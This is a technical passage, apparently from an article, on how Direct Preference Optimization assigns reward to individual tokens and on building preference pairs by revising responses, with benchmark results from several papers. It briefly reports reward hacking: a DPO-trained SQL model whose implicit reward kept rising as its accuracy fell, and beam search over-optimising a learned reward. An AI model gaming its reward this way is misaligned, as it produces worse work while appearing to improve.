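Harmless edits are another useful control. If "midday" in place of "noon" ranks as low as "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday", the rewards reflect unfamiliar wording rather than errors. Checking the original word's rank in the sound copy also helps, because names and numbers may get low rewards whether they are right or wrong.

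A fair test also plants errors where the reference model had a reasonable chance of getting the fact right. If the model nearly always writes the incorrect "Tuesday" at that point, the value of the unfinished response is already low before the mistake, so the mistake has an advantage close to 0.

### Salaries, sorted numbers and line breaks

The best-known evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is an unscored version of this test. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the open model Pythia 2.8B and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000. The correct summary reported this and described the job as entry-level. In the altered copy, the offer was "250k" and the job was a "management position".

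When Rafailov and colleagues coloured the tokens by reward, both changes stood out and the other tokens kept similar values. The second error stood out even though the text before it already contained the first. The paper's other examples include an "iPhone" in the summary of a post about video cameras, and a "busted knee".

This is encouraging, but the paper shows examples without a success rate. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for a large-scale study. The errors are also blatant, so they can get large negative rewards from tiny drops in probability. With beta at 0.1, a fall from 0.001 to 0.0002 gives a reward of −0.161, which is a larger penalty than "Tuesday" gets for falling from 0.3 to 0.1. The paper makes no comparison with harmless edits or with the reference model's probabilities.

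Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, reported a less favourable result for DPO, based on a single prompt. The task was to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number in the new arrangement. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across the two responses. They were lower for some wrong tokens, such as "13", but did not reflect subtler differences. Jiang and colleagues' own method, which revises the pairs and weights the tokens that differ, gave higher rewards to tokens such as "descending order" and penalised the wrong ones more clearly.

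This example is weak evidence against DPO because it covers only one prompt and was presented to support a competing method. When Jiang and colleagues tested how well the two methods ranked whole responses on held-out pairs, the difference was small. DPO ranked 72.19% of the pairs correctly, and their method ranked 73.60% correctly.

The complaint that DPO puts large rewards on punctuation and line breaks goes back to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. Their main example is a pair of solutions to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both solutions and little to key figures such as "$7" and "$133". Their discussion of the example doesn't mention punctuation, but the summary of their finding in *Se-DPO* does.

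Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before colouring the tokens. This makes some tokens look extreme even if the raw rewards are almost equal, so their picture and Jiang and colleagues' nearly uniform one could come from similar rewards. The neglected figures may simply have been predictable. If a correct figure follows from the arithmetic before it, the reference model already gives it a high probability, so its reward can't be much above 0.

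Line breaks are harder to explain. The reference model may be unsure whether to start a new line, and *Se-DPO* reports that where the reference model is uncertain, implicit rewards fluctuate most between late checkpoints (a rank correlation of 0.86). Line breaks may also reflect a real pattern in the data. Chen and colleagues collected solutions from nine models of different sizes, and if the stronger models formatted their work differently, line breaks would help predict whether a solution is correct.

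*Se-DPO* offers another explanation, that the noise occurs early in training. It infers this from how the ranking of tokens by reward shifts during a run and gradually settles. But Chen and colleagues trained their reward models for one full epoch, as long as the DPO runs in *Se-DPO*, so unfinished training is not an obvious cause.

These inspections show that DPO's token rewards sometimes highlight errors and sometimes miss them, but none measures how often the rewards highlight a planted error or a token that a person has marked as wrong.

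### Beam search over a DPO model

If token rewards carry useful information, searching for responses with high rewards should improve the output. With a DPO model, ordinary beam search does this without a separate reward model. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished responses, called beams, extends each by one token, and keeps the most probable results.

The link follows from the token-level derivation. For the best policy, the log-probabilities of the first $K+1$ tokens add up to

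$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\beta\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl[r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\bigr]+V^*(s_{K+1})-V^*(x)$$

Because the last term is the same for every response to the prompt, the most probable unfinished response is the one with the best combination of reward so far, closeness to the reference model, and expected future value. Other methods train a separate value model to guide such a search.

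Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 held-out Reddit posts, using models trained at three values of beta. GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one people preferred in the dataset. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. One sample summary produced with 20 beams runs on into a word-for-word copy of the post.

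Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a thorough search finds responses that score well on the learned reward without being good. A model trained with PPO on the same dataset showed a similar pattern. Two beams raised its win rate, but more than two lowered it and lengthened the summaries.

The experiment supports the idea that a DPO model's probabilities work like a learned reward, at least for a shallow search. It is much weaker evidence about credit for single tokens, because the judge saw only complete summaries. Part of the gain might also be unrelated to preferences. These experiments sampled at a temperature of 1 by default, which often produces unlikely words, and a search for probable text avoids them in any language model. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding unlikely words.

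### Why wording affects the reward

Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model, one based on the DPO log-ratio and the other on a small added output layer. Their comparison helps to explain why token rewards can go wrong. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response, holding the network's internal representations of the text fixed to simplify the mathematics.

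With the added layer, the new response's reward rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words affect the reward only through the representation, so a paraphrase with a similar representation also gets a higher reward.

With the log-ratio, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. Take a token $b$ in the chosen response, with context $s_b$, and a token $a$ in the new response, with context $s_a$. Their contribution is the similarity of the two contexts' representations times the coefficient

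$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a\mid s_b) - \pi(b\mid s_a) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid s_a)\,\pi(v\mid s_b)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For identical tokens, $\rho$ is positive. For different tokens it can be negative, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose the chosen answer says "noon", and in that context the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.6, "midday" 0.3, and many other tokens a tiny probability each. The sum in the last term is then about 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. For another "noon" in the same context, $\rho$ is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.45 = 0.25, so its reward rises. For "midday", $\rho$ is −0.3 − 0.6 + 0.45 = −0.45, so its reward falls even though it means the same thing, because raising the probability of "noon" takes probability away from other tokens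 at that position.

In the simplest case, with fixed representations and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio model gives equal rewards to any two tokens missing from its training data throughout training, so its accuracy on them stays at 50%. The added layer can rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Razin and colleagues also ran a small experiment, this time training all the parameters, on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The four chosen responses expressed agreement, and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these original responses perfectly. On new prompts with paraphrased responses, the added layer still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the log-ratio ranked only 1.9% correctly. This is far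 worse than guessing, and it means the log-ratio nearly always gave a higher reward to the paraphrase of the rejected response.

Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. The table gives average accuracies for the models trained on UltraFeedback (general chat) and for a second set trained on RewardMATH (mathematics).

| Training data | Test data | Added layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
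| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues do not explain why the log-ratio did better on mathematics and code after training on chat. But it was about 10 points worse on new examples from the chat dataset it was trained on, where the wording varies between responses even if the subject doesn't. After training on mathematics, it fell almost to chance on a different mathematics dataset that the added layer handled nearly perfectly.

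Chen and colleagues attribute some of the problems with DPO's token rewards to the reference model, which they say adds uncertainty and can produce outliers. Razin and colleagues found that removing the reference model did not close the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model. The gap also remained when they trained the added layer on the representations of all intermediate tokens, so the log-ratio's use of unfinished text does not explain it either.

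If the summed rewards rank two paraphrases in the wrong order, the individual token rewards can't all accurately reflect what makes each response good or bad. This is a strong reason to include harmless edits in a planted-error test.

Problems with unfamiliar tokens can also appear in a DPO model's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. DPO made 6 of 10 models less accurate when the training responses contained only the final query. In one faulty query from such a model, an incorrect token had an exceptionally high reward, although that token did not appear in the training data.

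In a closer study of one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked and then fell during training, while the average implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and take the rising reward as a sign that it overstates the quality of the model's outputs.

A simpler reading of the rising reward is that the policy is drifting from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the implicit reward equals beta times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. This average can't be negative, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether the outputs get better or worse. In a DPO run, it is therefore better used to monitor drift than quality.

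Adding step-by-step reasoning to the training responses helped all 10 models. In the one model studied closely, the average reward levelled off when accuracy did, and the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

### Token rewards as feedback for reinforcement learning

A practical test of token rewards is to train another model on them. Reinforced Token Optimization, a 2024 method that Chen and colleagues attribute to Zhong and colleagues, trains a model with DPO and then uses that model's token rewards in PPO. This gives PPO feedback on every token instead of only at the end of the response. If DPO has learned the right log-ratios, shaping theory guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

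Chen and colleagues tested DPO's token rewards against a conventional model that scores the whole response. They trained both reward models on the same pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained a much smaller policy, with 3 billion parameters, using either PPO or REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that raises the probability of each token in proportion to the reward. They also tested their own reward model, Q-RM, which uses no reference model and learns token scores in a separate network from the one that writes the text.

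The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training method | Reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | none | 45.33% | 22.40% |
| DPO on the policy itself | none | 48.98% | 24.98% |
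| PPO | whole response | 46.74% | 24.33% |
| PPO | DPO token rewards | 48.03% | 25.76% |
| PPO | Q-RM | 52.59% | 26.05% |
| REINFORCE | whole response | 48.58% | 26.53% |
| REINFORCE | DPO token rewards | 47.55% | 24.51% |
| REINFORCE | Q-RM | 53.28% | 27.07% |

On both benchmarks, DPO's token rewards did slightly better than whole-response rewards when used with PPO and slightly worse when used with REINFORCE. The lower mathematics score with REINFORCE came entirely from MATH, where accuracy was 26.55% with token rewards and 29.60% with whole-response rewards; on GSM8K, token rewards were a percentage point ahead. A third benchmark, on answering questions about a text, showed the same pattern, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

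The advantage with PPO may be partly due to the settings. Chen and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token, so a reward at the end of a response counts for only about 0.5% of its full value at a token 50 positions before it. This puts rewards given only at the end at a disadvantage.

Using a large reward model also had no clear advantage. In mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter policy did better when Chen and colleagues trained it directly with DPO on the same pairs than when they trained it on the token rewards of the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. A related reward model, which also uses the log-ratio but has a different training loss, did no better (47.00% with PPO and 46.70% with REINFORCE).

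Q-RM's results suggest that preference pairs contain more usable information about tokens than DPO's log-ratios capture. On GSM8K, the DPO reward model ranked whole responses more accurately than Q-RM did, but the policy trained with it was worse. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check on a reward model, therefore can't replace testing the token rewards themselves.

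## Making pairs by revising the rejected response

One way to make DPO's update fall on the right tokens without new mathematics is to change the pairs. Someone corrects the flaw in a response and leaves the rest unchanged. The corrected version becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

One of the separately written answers about the meeting was "Sure! According to the notice, the committee gathers every Tuesday at 12." A careful reviser might change it to "Sure! According to the notice, the committee gathers on Thursday at 12." The gradients of the ten tokens before the change now cancel, so DPO no longer penalises "According to the notice". The update falls on "every Tuesday" and "on Thursday", and partly on "at 12."

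The full procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a response from the model to be trained, so that training addresses mistakes the model really makes.
2. Have a reviser improve the response and copy everything else.
3. Check that the revision is better, and discard the pair if it is not, or if the original had nothing wrong with it.
4. Measure how much the two texts differ, to see whether the reviser followed the instruction to copy.

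### Measuring how alike two responses are

The usual measure of token overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For the flawed answer about the meeting, the measures come out as follows:

| Partner of the flawed answer | Jaccard similarity | Token edits | Edits divided by the longer length |
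|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday at noon, in the reading room." | 4/19 = 0.21 | 13 | 0.87 |
| The revision | 12/16 = 0.75 | 2 | 0.13 |

Jaccard similarity ignores word order and repetition, and common words and punctuation inflate it. Edit distance depends on the unit, since replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" takes one token edit but two character edits. It also grows with response length unless normalized. Neither measure distinguishes a correction from a harmless change, so replacing "12" with "noon" counts as much as correcting the day.

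Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore combined distance with an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. Their score for a pair is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses under the reference model. A high score means a large improvement for a small amount of change. Because $e_\Delta$ is a raw count, short responses get higher scores than long ones with the same margin.

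Across the models they trained, the average DCRM of the training data correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone, −0.55 for the probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose the best pair from an existing pool of sampled responses, without a reviser, and got better results in every setting. For responses sampled from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, this lowered the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356, so the selected pairs were still far from minimally different.

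Some pipelines check both the quality gap and the similarity. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, requires a minimum difference in score and discards pairs with a ROUGE-L above 0.95. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A filter like this suits separately sampled responses, where near-duplicates carry little information, but it would remove many good revisions. If a reviser corrects one word in a 40-word response, ROUGE-L is 39/40, or 0.975. (There is a case for some lower limit on the difference, because DPO can make both responses less likely when they are very similar.)

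### Who revises, and what the reviser sees

Most work uses a stronger language model as the reviser. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a method they called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). They prompted the reviser to act as a teacher and minimally improve a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying every part that needs no correction. The reviser gets no reference answer, so it can only fix mistakes it recognises.

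Jiang and colleagues proposed BMC (Bridging and Modeling Correlations) in the same month. Its reviser also sees the response that the original dataset labels as better. For question answering and mathematics, the prompt asks the reviser to change as few words as possible and to answer "None" if the response is already good enough. This check removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs, which kept DPO from penalising thousands of acceptable answers.

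A model can also revise its own answers. In *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a model follows instructions while another judges the results and revises the failures. A single revision often fails, so the reviser searches a tree of revisions, rewriting and judging until it finds a version it considers correct. For the smaller models, the reviser first learns from a stronger model's judgements and minimal revisions. The revised pairs had a string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for pairs of independent samples.

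Over three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 77.9% to 81.8%. Training without the revisions lowered the stricter, prompt-level score by 2.6 points. The reviser judged 90.5% of its final revisions correct, but GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%. If GPT-4o is right, about a fifth of the revised responses still broke the instruction, so a model that revises its own responses needs an outside check.

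Revisions can introduce style changes even when the reviser knows the answer. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. The model's answer says in one place that two of the restaurants are in Paris and in another that three are. The revision corrects the wrong count, but it also rewords most of the sentences and adds a remark about "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO will reinforce the remark as strongly as the correction. The word "engaging" in the reviser's prompt encourages such additions, and a reviser asked only to correct errors has less reason to make them.

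### CLAIR's four datasets

To find out whether revision itself helps, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs. These filters did not test whether a revision was better than the original.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap (Jaccard × 100) | Character edits |
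|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | Stronger model's revision of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy, judged | Better of two answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The other answer | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy, judged | Better of two answers by other models | The other answer | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | Stronger model's own answer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

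CLAIR is only 4 points ahead of ordinary on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the model to be trained, in overlap and needs 12% fewer edits, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that it has the best contrasts "by a wide margin". Two answers by one model to one prompt already have much in common. The reviser also rewrote a good deal of each answer, making more than a thousand character edits per pair. The experiment therefore tests moderately similar pairs with a targeted improvement, not pairs that differ in a word or two.

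The "stronger preferred" dataset is the most useful control. In both this dataset and CLAIR, a stronger model writes every chosen response, so the strength of the writer can't explain a difference between them.

### The anchored losses, APO-zero and APO-down

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also changed the loss. DPO only trains the model to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen even if both become more likely or both become less likely. Which is better depends on the data. Suppose the chosen responses score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, but the model already writes answers that score 9. Making the chosen responses more likely would then make the model worse. This could plausibly happen with UltraFeedback, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses.

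Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) specifies the direction for each response. Let $r^w = \beta\Delta(y^w)$ and $r^l = \beta\Delta(y^l)$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^w)+\sigma(r^l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^w)-\sigma(r^w-r^l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data where the chosen responses are better than the model's own. When they are worse, APO-down is the better fit, as it lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected response's more.

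The gradients show how this works. The slope of the logistic function is $s(x)=\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $x$ is 0 and shrinks towards 0 on either side. The coefficients on the gradients of the two log-probabilities are:

| Loss | Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| APO-zero | $+\beta\,s(r^w)$ | $-\beta\,s(r^l)$ |
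| APO-down | $\beta\,[s(m)-s(r^w)]$ | $-\beta\,s(m)$ |

With beta at 0.1, APO-zero starts with a weight of +0.025 on the chosen response and −0.025 on the rejected one. APO-down starts with 0 on the chosen response and −0.025 on the rejected one. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the margin $m$ grows and $s(m)$ falls below $s(r^w)$. The weight on the chosen response then becomes negative, so training pushes its likelihood down.

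Every token in a response still has the same coefficient, so neither loss separates the tokens that matter from those that don't. But both change the training signal on a beginning that the two responses share. Under DPO, the gradients from the two copies always cancel, while under APO-zero they cancel at the start of training but usually not afterwards. If the chosen response has reached a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of −3, their coefficients are +0.0197 and −0.0045, so the shared tokens get a net upward push of 0.015. The model therefore gets some direct training on the opening of a revised answer, which DPO can't provide.

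### What CLAIR's revisions gained

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset for 18 epochs with each of five objectives and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. The objectives were DPO, the two APO losses, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and KTO-pair. KTO-pair is a paired version of an earlier loss, and it pushes the chosen reward above the KL divergence from the reference model and the rejected reward below it.

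Their main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, on which the untrained model scored 41.45%. The table gives the change in points for the best of the 18 checkpoints:

| Objective | Revisions | On-policy, judged | Off-policy, judged | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | +4.00 | +1.10 | −5.00 |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 | +2.45 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
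| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.65 | +0.65 | −1.95 | +2.45 |
| APO-zero | **+7.65** | +4.65 | +0.80 | −1.70 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | +3.65 | +2.70 | −6.50 |

The comparison with the stronger model's unrevised answers is good evidence for revision. DPO on those answers reduced performance by 5.00 points, and every other loss that contrasts the two responses also reduced it. Imitating the same answers without a rejected response improved performance by 2.45 points, so the harm came from the contrast, which mixed differences in quality with every other difference between the two models.

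Revisions compare much less favourably with ordinary on-policy pairs. With DPO, those pairs gained 4.00 points and revisions only 0.55. Revisions gained more only when the loss was APO-zero. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, rewards under DPO first rose, as they did under APO-zero, and then fell, as they did under APO-down. A loss that lowers the rewards of the chosen responses loses much of the benefit of having a stronger model improve them.

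The best result should also be discounted somewhat, because it is the highest of 18 scores on the test itself. The 18 checkpoints gained 2.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98, so the best one is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. DPO on revisions lost 1.68 points on average. With 988 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points.

The gaps were smaller on a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions. With APO-zero, the best gain was 5.95 points from revisions and 5.35 from on-policy pairs. With DPO, revisions gained 5.05 points and on-policy pairs 5.20, so DPO's apparent failure on revisions was largely specific to one set of questions. Averaged over checkpoints, revisions with APO-zero still gained more than the best on-policy result, at 4.39 points compared with 3.06.

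More than half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that makes up 27% of the first version. Accuracy on it rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic, revisions reached 58.7%, compared with 64.3% for on-policy pairs.

On-policy pairs also did better on AlpacaEval 2, where their best gain in length-controlled win rate was 7.63 points, with APO-down, compared with 5.08 for revisions, with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because it has no known answers and its correction for length may fail when a model always writes long responses. The concern about length applies to some of their models but hardly to this comparison, because answers grew by 386 characters after training on the on-policy pairs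 and by 520 after training on revisions.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant differences more directly, with pairs they built by rule. In one task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and each rejected response lacked one of them. Accuracy rose when the chosen response added the missing sentence to the same story, but fell below that of the untrained model when the chosen response told a different story. In another task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. If the correct responses were in capitals and the wrong ones were not, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well.

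These tasks are artificial, but only the irrelevant difference varied, which isn't true of any comparison between CLAIR's datasets.

### BMC's revisions and token weights

BMC separates the effect of the pairs from the effect of the loss. Jiang and colleagues start from an existing preference pair and have GPT-4 edit the rejected response, using the chosen one as a reference. The edited response then replaces the chosen one in the training pair. For question answering and mathematics, the rejected responses came from the model to be trained. For general instructions, they came from other models in UltraFeedback, so these pairs are not on-policy.

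BMC then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ. An edit-distance algorithm finds these tokens in each response, and a token's log-ratio counts in the margin with the weight

$$\lambda_t = \begin{cases} 1+\min\left(\dfrac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\; c\right) & \text{if the token differs} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cap $c$ was 2 for general instructions, 2.5 for mathematics and 3 for question answering. Training treats the weight as a constant and does not differentiate through it.

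With a cap of 2, "Thursday" gets a weight of 3 when its probability is 0.5, and 2.25 once its probability has risen to 0.8. "Tuesday" at 0.3 would get 1 + 3.33, but the cap reduces this to 3. Since $1/\pi$ is never below 1, every differing token has a weight between 2 and 3, and those with a probability of 0.5 or less have exactly 3. The formula therefore mainly doubles or triples the influence of the edited tokens.

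Jiang and colleagues give less weight to wrong tokens that the model is confident in. They chose this after looking at wrong passages of several tokens, in which the first token usually had a low probability and the later ones had high probabilities because they followed naturally from the first. The weights therefore concentrate the penalty on the token where the response goes wrong. The drawback is that an error the model makes confidently from its first token gets the smallest extra weight, and its gradient is already small.

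The table shows the separate effects. The question-answering and mathematics columns give average accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the other columns give win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 59.0% | 47.6% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
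| DPO | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| DPO on revised pairs | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Weighted loss on original pairs | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Weighted loss on revised pairs | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the revised pairs alone added 4.6 points, the weighted loss alone added 1.7, and the two together added 6.4, about the sum of the separate gains. Most of the improvement came from the revised pairs.

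But the gain from the revised pairs disappears without the correction for length. On raw AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, DPO scored slightly lower when trained on the revised pairs than on the originals. The model trained on revised pairs wrote answers about a quarter shorter on AlpacaEval, and judge models tend to give long answers higher scores. The gain with the correction and the loss without it are therefore both compatible with better content in fewer words.

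BMC also did not beat every alternative that used the original data. SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, reached 21.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 26.6% on Arena-Hard. Adding BMC's data and weights to SimPO raised the AlpacaEval score only to 21.9%.

The reviser doesn't have to be the best model available. BMC scored 22.4% with GPT-4 as the reviser and 21.8% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Revising all 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs with GPT-4 cost about $876 at the time. The weights slowed training by less than 1%.

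### Which response to edit, and how much

Jiang and colleagues also compared four ways of editing a pair, all with the weighted loss:

| Edit | Reviser sees the other response | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the rejected response | yes | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% |
| Improve the rejected response | no | 64.3% | 49.2% | 19.8% |
| Worsen the chosen response | yes | 64.6% | 48.7% | 18.9% |
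| Worsen the chosen response | no | 63.9% | 48.6% | 17.6% |

Showing the reviser the other response helped both in improving bad responses and in damaging good ones. It helped most for general instructions, where the reviser has to guess what the labeller wanted. Improving worked better than damaging. Improved responses had a semantic similarity of 0.88 to the good responses they were meant to match, while damaged responses had a similarity of 0.73 to the bad ones. Jiang and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes.

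If similarity by itself made pairs useful, the most similar pairs in an ordinary dataset should be the best. Jiang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by edit distance relative to length, cut it into six equal bands, and trained a separate model on each, both before and after revision. These are the results for the four bands with the closest original pairs, as length-controlled win rates:

| Edit distance, original pairs | DPO on original pairs | Edit distance, revised pairs | DPO on revised pairs |
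|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 7.68% | 0.45 | 10.82% |
| 0.70 | 9.49% | 0.52 | 10.87% |
| 0.73 | 10.50% | 0.56 | 12.54% |
| 0.76 | 10.01% | 0.61 | 14.34% |

The original pairs in the other two bands, with distances of 0.83 and 0.95, scored 8.57% and 7.91%. The middle bands did best and the closest pairs did worst. When responses are written separately, two similar ones are often about equally good, so the label may reflect only a slight difference in quality.

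Jiang and colleagues report that revision helped in all six bands. Original pairs at a distance of 0.57 gave 7.68%, while revised pairs at 0.56 gave 12.54%. Since the distances are almost the same, the benefit must come from the kind of difference between the two responses, or from the prompts, which also vary between bands. Each result comes from a single run on about 10,000 pairs, so small gaps between neighbouring bands are unreliable.

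The bands also show that BMC's revisions, like CLAIR's, are not minimal. Even the closest revised pairs differ by edits equal to 45% of their length. Edit distance can catch a reviser that rewrites everything, but a low average doesn't guarantee a good dataset.

### Style that comes with the correction

A reviser with a recognisable style can make the same small stylistic change in thousands of pairs. DPO then learns that style quickly, because it is the most consistent difference in the data, while the corrected errors vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and Goyal saw an extreme form of this in unrevised pairs, each with one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. When they always labelled Gemma's response as better, training lowered the length-controlled win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.15% to 10.31%, and the model picked up features of Gemma's style,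 such as emojis. When a reward model labelled the same responses individually, the win rate rose to 20.01%.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) measured how often the two answers in a pair differ only in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara wanted a model to recall facts from documents it had already been trained on, and paired reference answers with the model's own answers to the same questions. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct. Ordinary DPO penalised these correct answers too and did not improve accuracy.

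Yamamoto and Kawahara keep the pairs in which the model's answer is correct and differs from the reference only in style, but swap their labels so that the model's answer becomes the chosen one. Discarding these pairs would not solve the problem, because the remaining pairs contain the same difference in style. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a real error, the swapped pairs get the weight $p/(1-p)$. For example, if a third of the pairs contain an error, the other two thirds are swapped and get a weight of 0.5. Their push away from the reference style then cancels the push towards it from the pairs with errors, which leaves the signal from the factual errors.

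The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, the swapped version improved accuracy where ordinary DPO had not. But swapping the labels also lowers the probability of most reference answers, including the token that ends them, and the model repeated itself endlessly until they left that token out of the loss.

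Their pairs were not revisions, but anyone who revises responses could use the same test. A judge model checks whether the original response in each pair contained an error. If many originals had no error, a model trained on the pairs mostly learns the reviser's style.

### Revised pairs in newer models

CLAIR and BMC date from August 2024, and the models in their main experiments are long out of date. Jiang and colleagues later repeated their comparison of BMC with DPO on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger and stronger base model. BMC raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.3% to 45.1% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 33.6% to 40.9%, bigger gains than on the older models. This experiment did not separate the effect of the revised data from the effect of the token weights.

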